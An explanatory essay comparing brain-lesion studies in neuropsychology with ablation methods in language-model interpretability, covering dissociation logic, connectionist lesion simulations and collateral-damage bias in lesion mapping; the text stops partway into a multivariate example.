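# Can the effects of brain damage confirm what ablation says about the parts of a neural network?

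## What do brain lesion studies and network ablations have in common?

Brain lesion studies and network ablations both lead to functional attributions, claims that a given part performs a given function. In neuropsychology, the study of how the brain supports thought and behaviour, the method is called lesion-deficit inference. When a stroke, an injury or an operation destroys part of a patient's brain and the patient loses some ability, the researcher concludes that the destroyed region had something to do with that ability. Ablation is the counterpart in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The researcher removes or overwrites a chosen part of the network and measures how the output changes.

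Neurologists have used the effects of lesions to infer what parts of the brain do for more than 150 years, and some interpretability researchers now want to use their data. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose using data from stroke patients as an outside reference for ablation results on language models. They object that current methods rely on measures internal to the network and lack external validation, meaning support from evidence gathered outside the network. Whether brain damage can provide such support depends first on how much the reasoning behind lesion studies has in common with the reasoning behind ablations.

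### From Broca's patient to maps of voxels

In April 1861 a man of about 50 named Leborgne came into the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital. Leborgne had not spoken for 21 years. He answered every question with the syllable "tan", said twice, and a gesture of his left hand, but he understood almost everything. When Broca asked how many years he had been in the hospital, he correctly answered 21 by opening his hand four times and then holding up one finger. He died within a week. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere. Most of it was in the frontal lobe, with the heaviest loss in the lobe's third convolution, one of the folds of the brain's surface.

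The cavity alone could not show which part of the brain speech depended on, because by then the damage had spread and Leborgne had also lost the use of his right arm and leg. Broca therefore used the order of events. Loss of speech had been the only symptom for ten years before the paralysis began. The state of the tissue suggested to Broca that the disease had started in the third frontal convolution and then reached the deeper structures that control movement, so he attributed the loss of speech to the damage in that convolution.

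Broca also set out what further cases would mean. If the lesions that abolish speech turned up in any convolution, speech had no particular seat. If they were always in the same convolution, that convolution was the seat. If they were always in one lobe but in different convolutions, one could localize speech only to a region. On the evidence he had, Broca called a seat in the frontal lobe "extremely probable" but left the choice of convolution open.

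Choosing among those outcomes takes many patients and a common map. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, trace how researchers got there. X-rays and CT scans let them locate lesions in living people, and they began to overlay the lesions of patients with the same deficit to see where the damage coincided. Overlays have a bias towards areas that large lesions reach, and they give no statistical test. Bates, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping*, supplied one. They took 101 people with speech or language impairments after a stroke in the left hemisphere and divided the image of the brain into voxels, small volumes that are the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At each voxel they split the patients into those whose lesion included it and those whose lesion did not, and compared the two groups' test scores:

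t = (mean score, voxel intact − mean score, voxel damaged) / standard error of the difference

A high t at a voxel means that damage there is associated with a clearly lower score. For speech fluency, the highest values were in the insula, a part of the cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and in the white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) under the parietal lobe. For comprehension, they were in the middle temporal gyrus. The region labeled Broca's area in textbooks was not among those most reliably associated with fluency. Leborgne had also lost his insula.

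### Necessity and involvement

Functional imaging can study healthy brains, so it doesn't depend on finding patients with brain damage, but a region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Moore and colleagues accordingly credit lesion mapping with finding regions that are "necessary for (not just involved in)" a function. Fellows (2012) likewise argues in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology* that lesion studies provide evidence about causes, while most other methods available for human brains yield correlations.

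Eyeblink conditioning shows that a brain region can be active during learning without being necessary for it. An animal repeatedly receives a signal, such as a tone, followed by a puff of air to the eye, and learns to blink at the signal. Early in training, cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, fire more around the time of the puff. Their firing then shifts to the signal, in parallel with the blink. *The little brain and the seahorse*, a review of links between the hippocampus and the cerebellum, reports that animals do not need hippocampal activity to learn the standard version of the task. Hippocampal lesions disrupt only certain variants, including one with an empty interval between signal and puff. An observer with only the recordings would probably have concluded that the hippocampus plays a leading role.

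If damage to region X reliably destroys ability Y, then X is necessary for Y in the sense that anyone who still has Y must have a working X. It does not follow that everyone who has lost Y has a damaged X, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* states explicitly. Ernest Auburtin, a colleague of Broca's, defended something close to the converse. He accepted that many frontal lesions leave speech intact, but held that loss of speech was a certain sign of frontal damage, and he offered to give up the doctrine if anyone produced one well-described exception.

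*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses a more basic objection from the biologist Grobstein, that lesions can never prove a circuit necessary because damage in one place may prevent an adequate circuit elsewhere from affecting behaviour. The paper accepts this where the effects of a lesion change over time or differ between people, and rejects it where they do not. It also raises the case of a patient who recovers once surviving tissue adapts, which makes it unclear whether the lost region was necessary. It seems safest to read "necessary" as short for "necessary in this brain, as it was organised at the time of testing".

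### Focal and diffuse damage

The inference is easiest to follow when the damage is focal, meaning confined to one place. The standard example is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. To treat his epilepsy, a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus. Afterwards, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into lasting memory (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015, *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*). Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. Even this lesion had effects elsewhere in the brain, because it cut fibres running to distant areas.

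Leborgne also had diffuse damage, which is spread thinly over much of the brain. His brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 grams below the average for men of his age. Broca removed the same pieces from a healthy brain that the cavity had consumed in Leborgne's, and they weighed only 50 grams. The rest of the deficit had to come from shrinkage throughout both hemispheres. Leborgne's general intelligence had also declined, which Broca attributed to the destruction of most of the frontal lobe together with the general shrinkage, rather than to damage in a single spot.

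Some neuropsychologists have little use for the location of a lesion. *From Action to Cognition* notes that many worked with patients whose damage was relatively diffuse, because they wanted to learn which abilities can fail separately. A patient who can read but not name objects provides evidence about how the mind is organised, even if no one knows where the damage is. Researchers do need to know the location to attribute an ability to a particular brain region.

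### The parts of a language model

The anatomy of an artificial network is fully known. Almost all current language models are transformers, which take in a text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. The list starts as an entry from a table, and each layer in turn updates it by adding some amount to each number. The list is therefore a running sum of the original entry and everything the layers have added so far. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream.

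Two kinds of component within a layer contribute to the sum. Attention heads carry information between tokens. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head working at "cabinet" can fetch from "keys" the information that the subject is plural, which the model needs in order to predict "are". Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, passes it through a fixed curve to get its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the list in proportion to that activation. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

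new sum = old sum + outputs of the heads + (activation × pattern), added up over all neurons

After the last layer the model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

Information in the running sum can be spread across many of its numbers. A list of 5,000 numbers is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Let x be the list, and let v be a vector of length one that points along the direction. Then x·v, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far x extends along v. If x·v is high whenever the subject is plural and low whenever it is singular, the direction carries grammatical number, even if no single entry does. A researcher can ablate the direction by subtracting (x·v)v from x, which leaves the part of x at right angles to v unchanged.

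Single neurons would be a simpler unit, but one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for looking beyond neurons, but warns that linear directions may not capture everything either. Here, a component is any part that a researcher can ablate: a neuron, a head, a layer, a matrix of weights or a direction.

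### The shared form of argument

*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) was an early use of ablation that drew openly on biology. It studied a small network that steered a robot's metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Lillian and colleagues divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons, set the weights of one group at a time to zero, and compared the steering commands before and after. Removing certain groups made the commands swing strongly to the right, so they inferred that those groups normally push the commands left. They trained the network from scratch five times, and groups with similar effects recurred in most of the runs. No single removal abolished the robot's ability to carry out an action. They saw both localisation of function and resilience in these results, as in brains, but conceded that the grouping was arbitrary and that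 neurons in one group might do different things.

Broca's argument and the robot experiment have the same skeleton:

1. The intact system performs task T at a certain level.
2. The system without X performs T worse.
3. Therefore X contributes to T.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* calls this scheme single-element perturbation analysis, and includes in it both historical cases of brain damage and recent experiments that manipulate chosen neurons in living animals. The scheme shows only that a part contributes to a task, which is true both of a part that computes the answer and of one that merely keeps the rest of the system running. To attribute a specific function to the part, researchers add evidence that damaging it affects some tasks but not others. Ideally this is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, while another does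 the reverse.

Geiger and colleagues have put the network version into mathematical form. Their theory, causal abstraction, states when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. Roughly, each intervention on the network must have a counterpart in the simple model, and the two must lead to matching results. They treat ablation, which they introduce by way of brain lesions, as a special case that needs only three variables: the input x, the output y, and a switch z that can be 0 or 1. Both x and z influence y, and neither influences the other. Suppose a researcher tries to erase the concept "dog" from a network that captions pictures. Then:

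- if z = 1 and the picture contains a dog, y is a degraded caption;
- in every other case, y is whatever the unaltered network would produce.

The switch is 0 when the component has the value the input would normally give it, and 1 when the researcher has replaced that value with another, such as zero, an average, noise or a value from another input. The three-variable model is an exact summary only if the ablation spoils captions of dogs in the expected way and leaves other captions unchanged, so the definition requires selectivity.

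The model contains no variable for the concept itself, such as a "dog" or "no dog" value that the network computes and passes on. Geiger and colleagues therefore conclude that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept but "do not characterize how that concept is used". The voxel maps of Bates and colleagues have the same structure, because the analysis classifies each patient as damaged or undamaged at a given voxel and compares the two groups' scores.

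Lesion studies and network ablations differ in how the damage comes about. Nobody assigns strokes at random, and patients rarely have test scores from before the stroke, so researchers compare different people, who may have differed all along. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* therefore classes the lesion approach as only quasi-experimental, and mentions that unnoticed earlier strokes may distort the comparison. With a network, the researcher picks the component, runs the same inputs with and without it, and can undo the damage afterwards.

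### What "validate" could mean

Someone who says that neuropsychology validates ablation may be making any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The claim may be about ablation as a method rather than about any particular component. Neurologists have learned a great deal by studying what fails when part of a brain is gone, and this record is supposed to be evidence that the same procedure works in networks. Fridriksson and colleagues appeal to this record when they describe lesion-symptom mapping as the "gold standard" for causal claims about brain and behaviour. The strength of the argument depends on how good the record is and whether networks share the features of brains that made the inference succeed.

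Suppose that a model with a damaged layer starts calling a sheep a goat, and that patients with damage in a certain part of the temporal lobe make the same kind of mistake. A researcher might take the agreement as evidence that this layer handles word meaning. Fridriksson and colleagues reason similarly, arguing that corresponding errors are evidence that the component carries out computations related to those of the damaged brain region. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same agreement would have been if the layer did something else.

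Finally, someone may mean only that the checks neuropsychologists developed for lesions are worth reusing on networks. Moore and colleagues list several. Researchers adjust for lesion size, because a large lesion is more likely to hit something important wherever it falls, and they draw no conclusions about regions damaged in none or all of their patients. In a network, a counterpart to the first check is the matched control, an ablation of other components, matched in number and location, that shows how much harm arbitrary damage does. Reusing a check requires no patient data, and it assumes no similarity between a brain and a language model except that the argument about each has the same form.

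## When does a deficit show what the damaged part was for?

Patients with brain damage sometimes fail a test simply because it is hard. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats that lost more than 15% of the cortex had serious trouble with a complex maze they had learned, wherever the damage was. Rats that had lost as much as half the cortex still ran a simpler maze. These failures don't suggest that any one area specialises in complex mazes. But rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to the area striata, a visual area of the cortex.

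Davies's *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's analysis of how neuropsychologists argue, connects these results with a warning Hans-Lukas Teuber gave in 1955. Any lesion large enough to cause symptoms may have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which perhaps depends on its size. Only the specific effect is evidence of what the damaged part was for.

### Single and double dissociations

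To separate the two effects, researchers give the patient a second task. H.M., who could form no lasting memories after his operation, could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but not another. It is weak evidence for two separate systems, because the impaired task may just be more demanding. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares it to a knee injury that impairs running but not walking, although both depend on the knee. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. On that view, H.M. had lost only the additional machinery that long-term memory requires.

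After a head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, a patient known as KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned pairs of words normally. Tim Shallice, one of the psychologists who studied him, called the case "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of it. No lesion could have this effect if long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needs. H.M. and KF together form a double dissociation. Davies describes how KF's case shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

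Shallice later showed that two opposite dissociations can still come from a single system. Suppose that two tasks draw on one resource, that damage reduces it, and that neither score ever rises as it shrinks. Task I holds up well until the damage is severe and then collapses, while Task II declines steadily. Two invented patients might score as follows:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
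| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

Patient A may do better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B the reverse, only because B has more of the same damage. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. To exclude it, he compared the patients with each other on each task, requiring A to beat B on Task I and B to beat A on Task II. No single resource can produce this crossover if having more of it never lowers a score. Let r be the amount of the resource that a patient has left, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on Tasks I and II. If A has at least as much left as B, then f(r_A) ≥ f(r_B) and g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B), so B cannot beat A on either task. Likewise, if B has at least as much left as A, A cannot beat B on either task.

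A crossover therefore rules out difficulty as the explanation, provided that there is only one resource and that losing some of it never helps. But it does not prove that the tasks use separate mechanisms. Shallice's example was two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field, one 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other 15 degrees. Each patient can see where the other is blind, even though the cells that serve the two places do the same job.

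### Do the undamaged parts work as before?

A researcher who infers how a normal system works from a damaged one has to assume something about the parts that survived. In the 1980s, the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza spelled out three assumptions: that everyone's mind has the same components before the damage (universality), that brain damage can impair some components and spare others (fractionation), and that a patient's system is the normal one apart from a local change (transparency). Caramazza also objected to averaging over patients, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different components. The voxel maps described earlier average over patients, so they depend on the further assumption that damage to a given voxel has much the same effect in everyone.

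Caramazza put his argument in symbols, which Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992) examine in their critique *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?* If M is the normal system, L the lesion and M* the damaged system, then

M* = M + L

The researcher infers M* from the patient's performance, then infers M from M*. If the lesion also changes what the surviving parts do, the equation needs another term, which the researcher doesn't know.

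Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argues that what she calls the locality assumption, the premise that undamaged parts go on working as before, is probably false in general. The assumption would hold if the mind consisted of modules that each worked without drawing on information held elsewhere, but Farah thinks that processing is graded, distributed and interactive. She discusses patients who have selective trouble with knowledge of living things, with moving visual attention away from something, or with consciously recognising faces. In all three cases, she argues, giving up locality leads to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

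Kosslyn and Intriligator illustrate the problem with a patient called RV, who had a lesion in the left frontal lobe and reduced metabolism in a visual region far behind it. RV had to judge shapes made by filling in cells of a grid, and unlike healthy people he took longer the more complex the shape was. This effect of complexity vanished when the experimenters removed the grid lines, although he was no faster overall, and it did not return when they covered the shapes with random visual noise. That counts against the explanation that he had lost some of his ability to encode lines and corners. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest instead that the damage had slowed his encoding of shape, so that his intact system for encoding locations finished first. That system needs more time for every additional filled cell, and in healthy people it is too slow to affect the answer. If they are right, the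 effect of complexity, which was the most conspicuous feature of RV's performance, came from a part that was working normally.

Defenders of lesion inference have several replies. Caramazza argued that it is justified if in practice it yields real insight into normal cognition. Kosslyn and Intriligator answer that it is hard to tell when it has done so without computational models or facts about the brain. Max Coltheart, another neuropsychologist, assumed only that damage can remove components and never adds new ones. RV is not a counterexample, because he was using a component he already had. Plaut (1994) gave a third reply in the title of *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*.

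When a researcher ablates one component of an artificial network, every other component keeps its weights and responds to any given input exactly as before, so in that sense locality holds. But the later components now receive different inputs, so their outputs can change, and some of those changes may compensate for the damage. If nobody retrains the network, we can therefore rely on Coltheart's weaker assumption, but not on the premise that Farah attacks.

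### Opposite deficits from one network

Researchers can also test lesion inference on small networks whose structure they know. In an influential 1991 study, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice modelled deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "river" aloud as "ocean". Patients with this disorder also confuse words that look alike, which had puzzled researchers because errors of meaning and errors of appearance seemed to require two different lesions. Hinton and Shallice trained a network to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes how they then cut connections, removed units or added noise. Lesions throughout the network produced both kinds of error. Even damage confined to the part that dealt only with meaning caused confusions between words that looked alike, so a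 visual error was not evidence of damage to a visual stage.

The earlier version's 40 words were all concrete nouns. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built a new version to compare concrete and abstract words. They used 20 concrete–abstract pairs that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role", and represented each meaning with a subset of 98 features, such as having legs or relating to money. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7. Activity passed from the letters through ten intermediate units to the meaning units, then to the units for speech sounds. The meaning units also exchanged activity with ten clean-up units, which turned a first approximation of a meaning into the exact one. Every word used both the direct pathway and the clean-up loop.

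The undamaged network pronounced all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, with 50 different lesions for each location and severity. Some of the average scores were:

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
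| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The first and last rows pass Shallice's test. The network with damage near the letters did better on concrete words, by 52.7% to 28.4%, and the network with damage to the clean-up loop did better on abstract words, by 42.7% to 25.4%. The lesions were also in different places, as Teuber's original definition required. Real patients show a similar contrast. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% and 55%. Someone who knew only the scores could easily conclude that one part of the network was for abstract words and another for concrete words.

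The network had no such parts. Plaut and Shallice attribute the result to concrete words having more features than abstract ones. These features strongly engage the clean-up units, which can then repair the effects of damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words get less of this help and depend more on the direct pathway, so damage to that pathway impairs them more. When the clean-up loop is mostly gone, concrete words lose their support, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words unaided. The activity of the clean-up units fits this account, since they settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words and stayed closer to 0.5 for abstract ones. But Plaut and Shallice had also predicted that the network's states before clean-up would reflect meaning better for abstract words, and they found the opposite.

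Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used this kind of result to argue generally against inferring modules from opposite deficits. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two pathways do contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word. That seems right, but it doesn't justify inferring a pathway's function from the deficit. The lesions correctly showed that the pathways differ, but not that the clean-up loop sharpens meanings, which would have been hard to infer from a list of the words the network got wrong.

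Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only two sets of connections, from letters to meaning and among the meaning units. They trained it ten times and made ten copies of each trained network, which gave them 100 simulated patients. When they damaged the connections from the letters, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units led only to deficits for concrete words. Random lesions to a single set of connections could therefore produce either deficit. However, Malharin and colleagues counted any difference in performance between the two kinds of word, whereas a neuropsychologist would want a statistically significant one.

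Small networks can also mislead. Bullinaria found that a single unit in one may contribute so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce dissociations in arbitrary directions. In larger networks trained on a mixture of regular and irregular items, these double dissociations disappeared, and damage consistently affected the irregular items more. He could bring them back only by making the irregular items about 30 times as frequent and comparing two kinds of damage. His results limit how often a distributed network should yield a double dissociation, but they don't affect Plaut and Shallice's explanation, which depends on how the words differ.

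The training examples can also affect which category damage impairs more. Guest and colleagues rebuilt a model that names animals and artefacts. In the original study, cutting connections had impaired both categories, while adding noise to the weights had impaired animals more. When Guest and colleagues trained the model on an earlier set of examples, cutting connections impaired artefacts more than animals.

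### Proof and best explanation

If double dissociations were supposed to prove that separate modules exist, one counterexample would be fatal. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed such a rule. Like other scientists they infer the best of the available explanations, and the networks have added candidates to the list. In this view a double dissociation changes the odds between a theory with two routes and a theory with one, as Bayes' theorem describes:

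new odds = old odds × (probability of the dissociation if there are two routes / its probability if there is one)

The odds are the probability of the two-route theory divided by the probability of the one-route theory. The fraction in brackets measures how much the evidence changes these odds, and it is large only when a double dissociation would be unlikely if there were only one route.

An experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow provides the data to estimate that probability. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs kept at least 95% of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed the reverse. Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation with one route at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance that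 two copies drawn at random would include one of each kind (2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720)).

But neuropsychologists see many patients and write about the most striking, rather than drawing two at random. In a series of 1,000 such lesions, the chance of meeting at least one of the rare kind is about 7%, and the common kind would almost certainly turn up too. Even if a two-route theory made both kinds certain, the double dissociation would then raise the odds of that theory by a factor of only about 14. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, makes a related point, describing apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the tails of a bell curve.

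The relative frequency of the two deficits is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow found a ratio of 126 to 1 in a network with one route, and expected a more even balance from a network with two. Among patients, an advantage for concrete words is common, and Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient, CAV, with the opposite pattern. This imbalance is some evidence against separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although it could also result from where the modules lie in the brain.

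A single dissociation can also be informative if a theory has trouble explaining it. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and Chater notes that this is a challenge for some kinds of network model. He concludes that each case must be judged on its own merits, alongside any other evidence.

### Dissociations in current language models

Researchers now run the same test on language models, where they can study far more lesions than they could in patients. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, each domain corresponds to a different brain network.

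Every task consisted of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that mattered for a task, Han and colleagues gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two problems and the model's answer is sensitive to that activation. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, and measured accuracy on another task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of the 46 tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when the tasks came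 from different domains.

| Neurons ablated | Drop on tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern. The undamaged models did about equally well in all four domains, every ablation removed the same share of neurons, and some ablations hurt one domain more than another while others did the reverse. The results are good evidence that the models rely on partly different neurons for the four domains.

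These results are weaker evidence that a given set of neurons performs, say, social reasoning. In Plaut and Shallice's network, opposite deficits came from a difference in the words, and Han and colleagues' tasks also differ in their words. Problems about physics mention materials and problems about social life mention feelings, so the neurons might represent those subjects without doing the reasoning. To address this, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older model that can represent what such words mean but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, they found a division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning. They also report that the overlap between tasks carries information beyond the similarity of the texts. Both findings make vocabulary a less likely explanation. Still, the comparison with GPT-2 is hard to interpret,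 because a model that cannot do a task may have no mechanism for doing it.

The averages also make the match with the human brain look more direct than it is. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested directly against brain responses.

A study of smaller models gives a less tidy picture. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five about its use, such as recalling a capital city. They object that ablating a few parts only identifies parts that are necessary, and may miss others that also contribute. They therefore looked for circuits, small subsets of the connections between a model's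 components that are enough to do the task when everything outside them carries values from a different input. To measure this they used

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score of the fully corrupted model) / (score of the intact model − score of the fully corrupted model)

and kept the smallest circuit they found that reached 85%. They then compared circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 between two tasks about form, 0.11 between two tasks about use, and 0.11 between one of each. If the models had a unified language network like the one that many neuroscientists find in the brain, the tasks about form should have overlapped much more with one another.

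Han and colleagues, by contrast, found substantial overlap among language tasks. Their models were larger, and they compared neurons, whereas Hanna and colleagues compared connections. The choice of tasks may also matter, because three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are variants of agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this man" and "these men". Tasks this similar would share neurons even in a model with no general language system.

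Hanna and colleagues did find a separation between tasks about form and tasks about use when they ran the circuit for one task on another. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. The shared connections may be few but important. Unlike a lesion study, this second test keeps one small part and disables the rest. Patients cannot provide comparable evidence, because nobody can observe a language region at work in a person who has lost the rest of the brain.

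## What goes wrong when several regions are damaged together?

When researchers ablate a network, they choose which parts to remove, whereas a stroke destroys tissue that depended on the blocked artery. Two regions fed by the same artery are often damaged together, even if they have unrelated functions. Damage to a region that matters for some ability therefore tends to come with damage to regions that are irrelevant to that ability. The voxel maps described earlier are made by testing each voxel separately, which can make damage to the irrelevant regions look like the cause of the deficit.

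### How an irrelevant region can look critical

Suppose that an ability depends on region A, which has two halves, A1 and A2, and that damage to either half destroys the ability. Region B has nothing to do with it. A researcher examines 100 patients:

| Patients | A1 | A2 | B | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | damaged | intact | damaged | yes |
| 30 | intact | damaged | damaged | yes |
| 5 | intact | intact | damaged | no |
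| 35 | intact | intact | intact | no |

The researcher takes one region at a time and correlates damage there with the deficit. Let a be the number of patients with both the damage and the deficit, b the number with only the damage, c the number with only the deficit, and d the number with neither. The correlation is then

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For B, the four numbers are 60, 5, 0 and 35, so r = 2,100/2,337 = 0.90. For A1, they are 30, 0, 30 and 40, so r = 1,200/2,245 = 0.53, and A2 has the same value. B, the irrelevant region, therefore has by far the strongest association with the deficit.

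B correlates so strongly with the deficit because every patient with the deficit has damage there, whereas only half of them have damage to A1. The 30 patients with damage to A2 count as evidence against A1, although their lesions are in the right region. Only the five patients with damage to B alone show that B's correlation is misleading. Among the 40 patients whose A is intact, nobody has the deficit, whether or not B is damaged. Without those five patients, the correlation for B would be 1.00.

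### Invented functions in real strokes

It is hard to measure how large this error is in practice, because researchers would have to know already where a function is, which is what they use lesion maps to discover. Mah, Husain and colleagues got around this in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (2014) by combining real lesions with invented functions.

Mah and colleagues took the scans of 581 stroke patients and mirrored them where necessary, so that each patient's largest lesion was in the same hemisphere. Then they picked a voxel and pretended that some function depended on it alone. Patients whose lesion included that voxel counted as impaired, and all others as unimpaired. They ran the standard test at every voxel and measured the distance from the centre of the significant area to the voxel they had picked. They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels damaged in at least four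 patients.

The errors from collateral damage followed the branching of the arteries, so they did not cancel out as errors in random directions would. The analysis misplaced functions from the cortex into the deep white matter, and from the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. The mean displacement was 15.7 mm, which is enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, a study of people with language problems after a stroke, reports very similar displacements, with the largest typically at the edges of the middle cerebral artery's territory.

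Few real functions depend on a single voxel, so Mah and colleagues also simulated deficits that depended on Brodmann areas, which are regions of cortex distinguished by their cell structure. They gave each patient with damage to at least 20% of an area a 90% chance of the deficit. The mean displacement was 15.9 mm, or 15.2 mm when they used the most significant voxel instead of the centre of the significant area.

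Mah and colleagues then simulated a function with two locations, based on a real dispute about neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice things on one side of space. Some evidence links neglect to Brodmann area 39 in the parietal lobe and area 44 in the frontal lobe, but another lesion study had placed it in the superior temporal gyrus, which is in neither lobe. In the simulation, damage to either area 39 or area 44 caused the deficit, and the standard analysis put the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus. The earlier lesion result is therefore what we might expect to see if neglect came from areas 39 and 44, though the simulation doesn't prove that it does.

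Mah and colleagues used no real deficits in their study, so one could object that it can't show how wrong real lesion maps are. They reply that real deficits would add a second source of error, so real maps can only be worse. That is a little too strong, since the two errors could point in opposite directions, but there is no obvious reason why they would usually cancel.

Other kinds of damage are also unevenly distributed. Moore and colleagues mention tumours and head injuries in their earlier guide, and the same question arises for white matter hyperintensities, patches of damaged white matter that are common in old age.

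### Why more patients do not solve the problem

The error in these maps is a bias, so unlike random error, it does not shrink as the sample grows. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the researcher in the example would still find correlations of 0.90 and 0.53, and would only be more certain of them. Repeating the study elsewhere would reproduce the error, because arteries follow much the same course in everyone.

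Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. Voxel-by-voxel tests would work well for this disease, and the map would steadily improve with more patients. This would be true even if a function depended on several areas, although finding them all would take more patients. They conclude that lesion mapping becomes misleading when the pattern of lesions is complicated, whereas the complexity of the brain itself makes mapping harder.

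In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 analyses of invented functions using the lesions of 959 patients. As samples grew, the maps covered more of the true region, but a larger share of the marked voxels fell outside it. Results improved on every measure when more of the patients had damage to the true region. An earlier simulation study by Ivanova and colleagues found smaller displacements in larger samples, so extra patients can still help. A larger sample should also contain more of the rare patients who have damage to B alone, but testing one region at a time makes little use of them.

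### Analysing all regions together

Lesion mapping that tests one voxel or region at a time is called univariate. A multivariate analysis puts them all into one model and gives each a weight. For the 100 patients, such a model could be

deficit = w₁ × A1 + w₂ × A2 + w₃ × B

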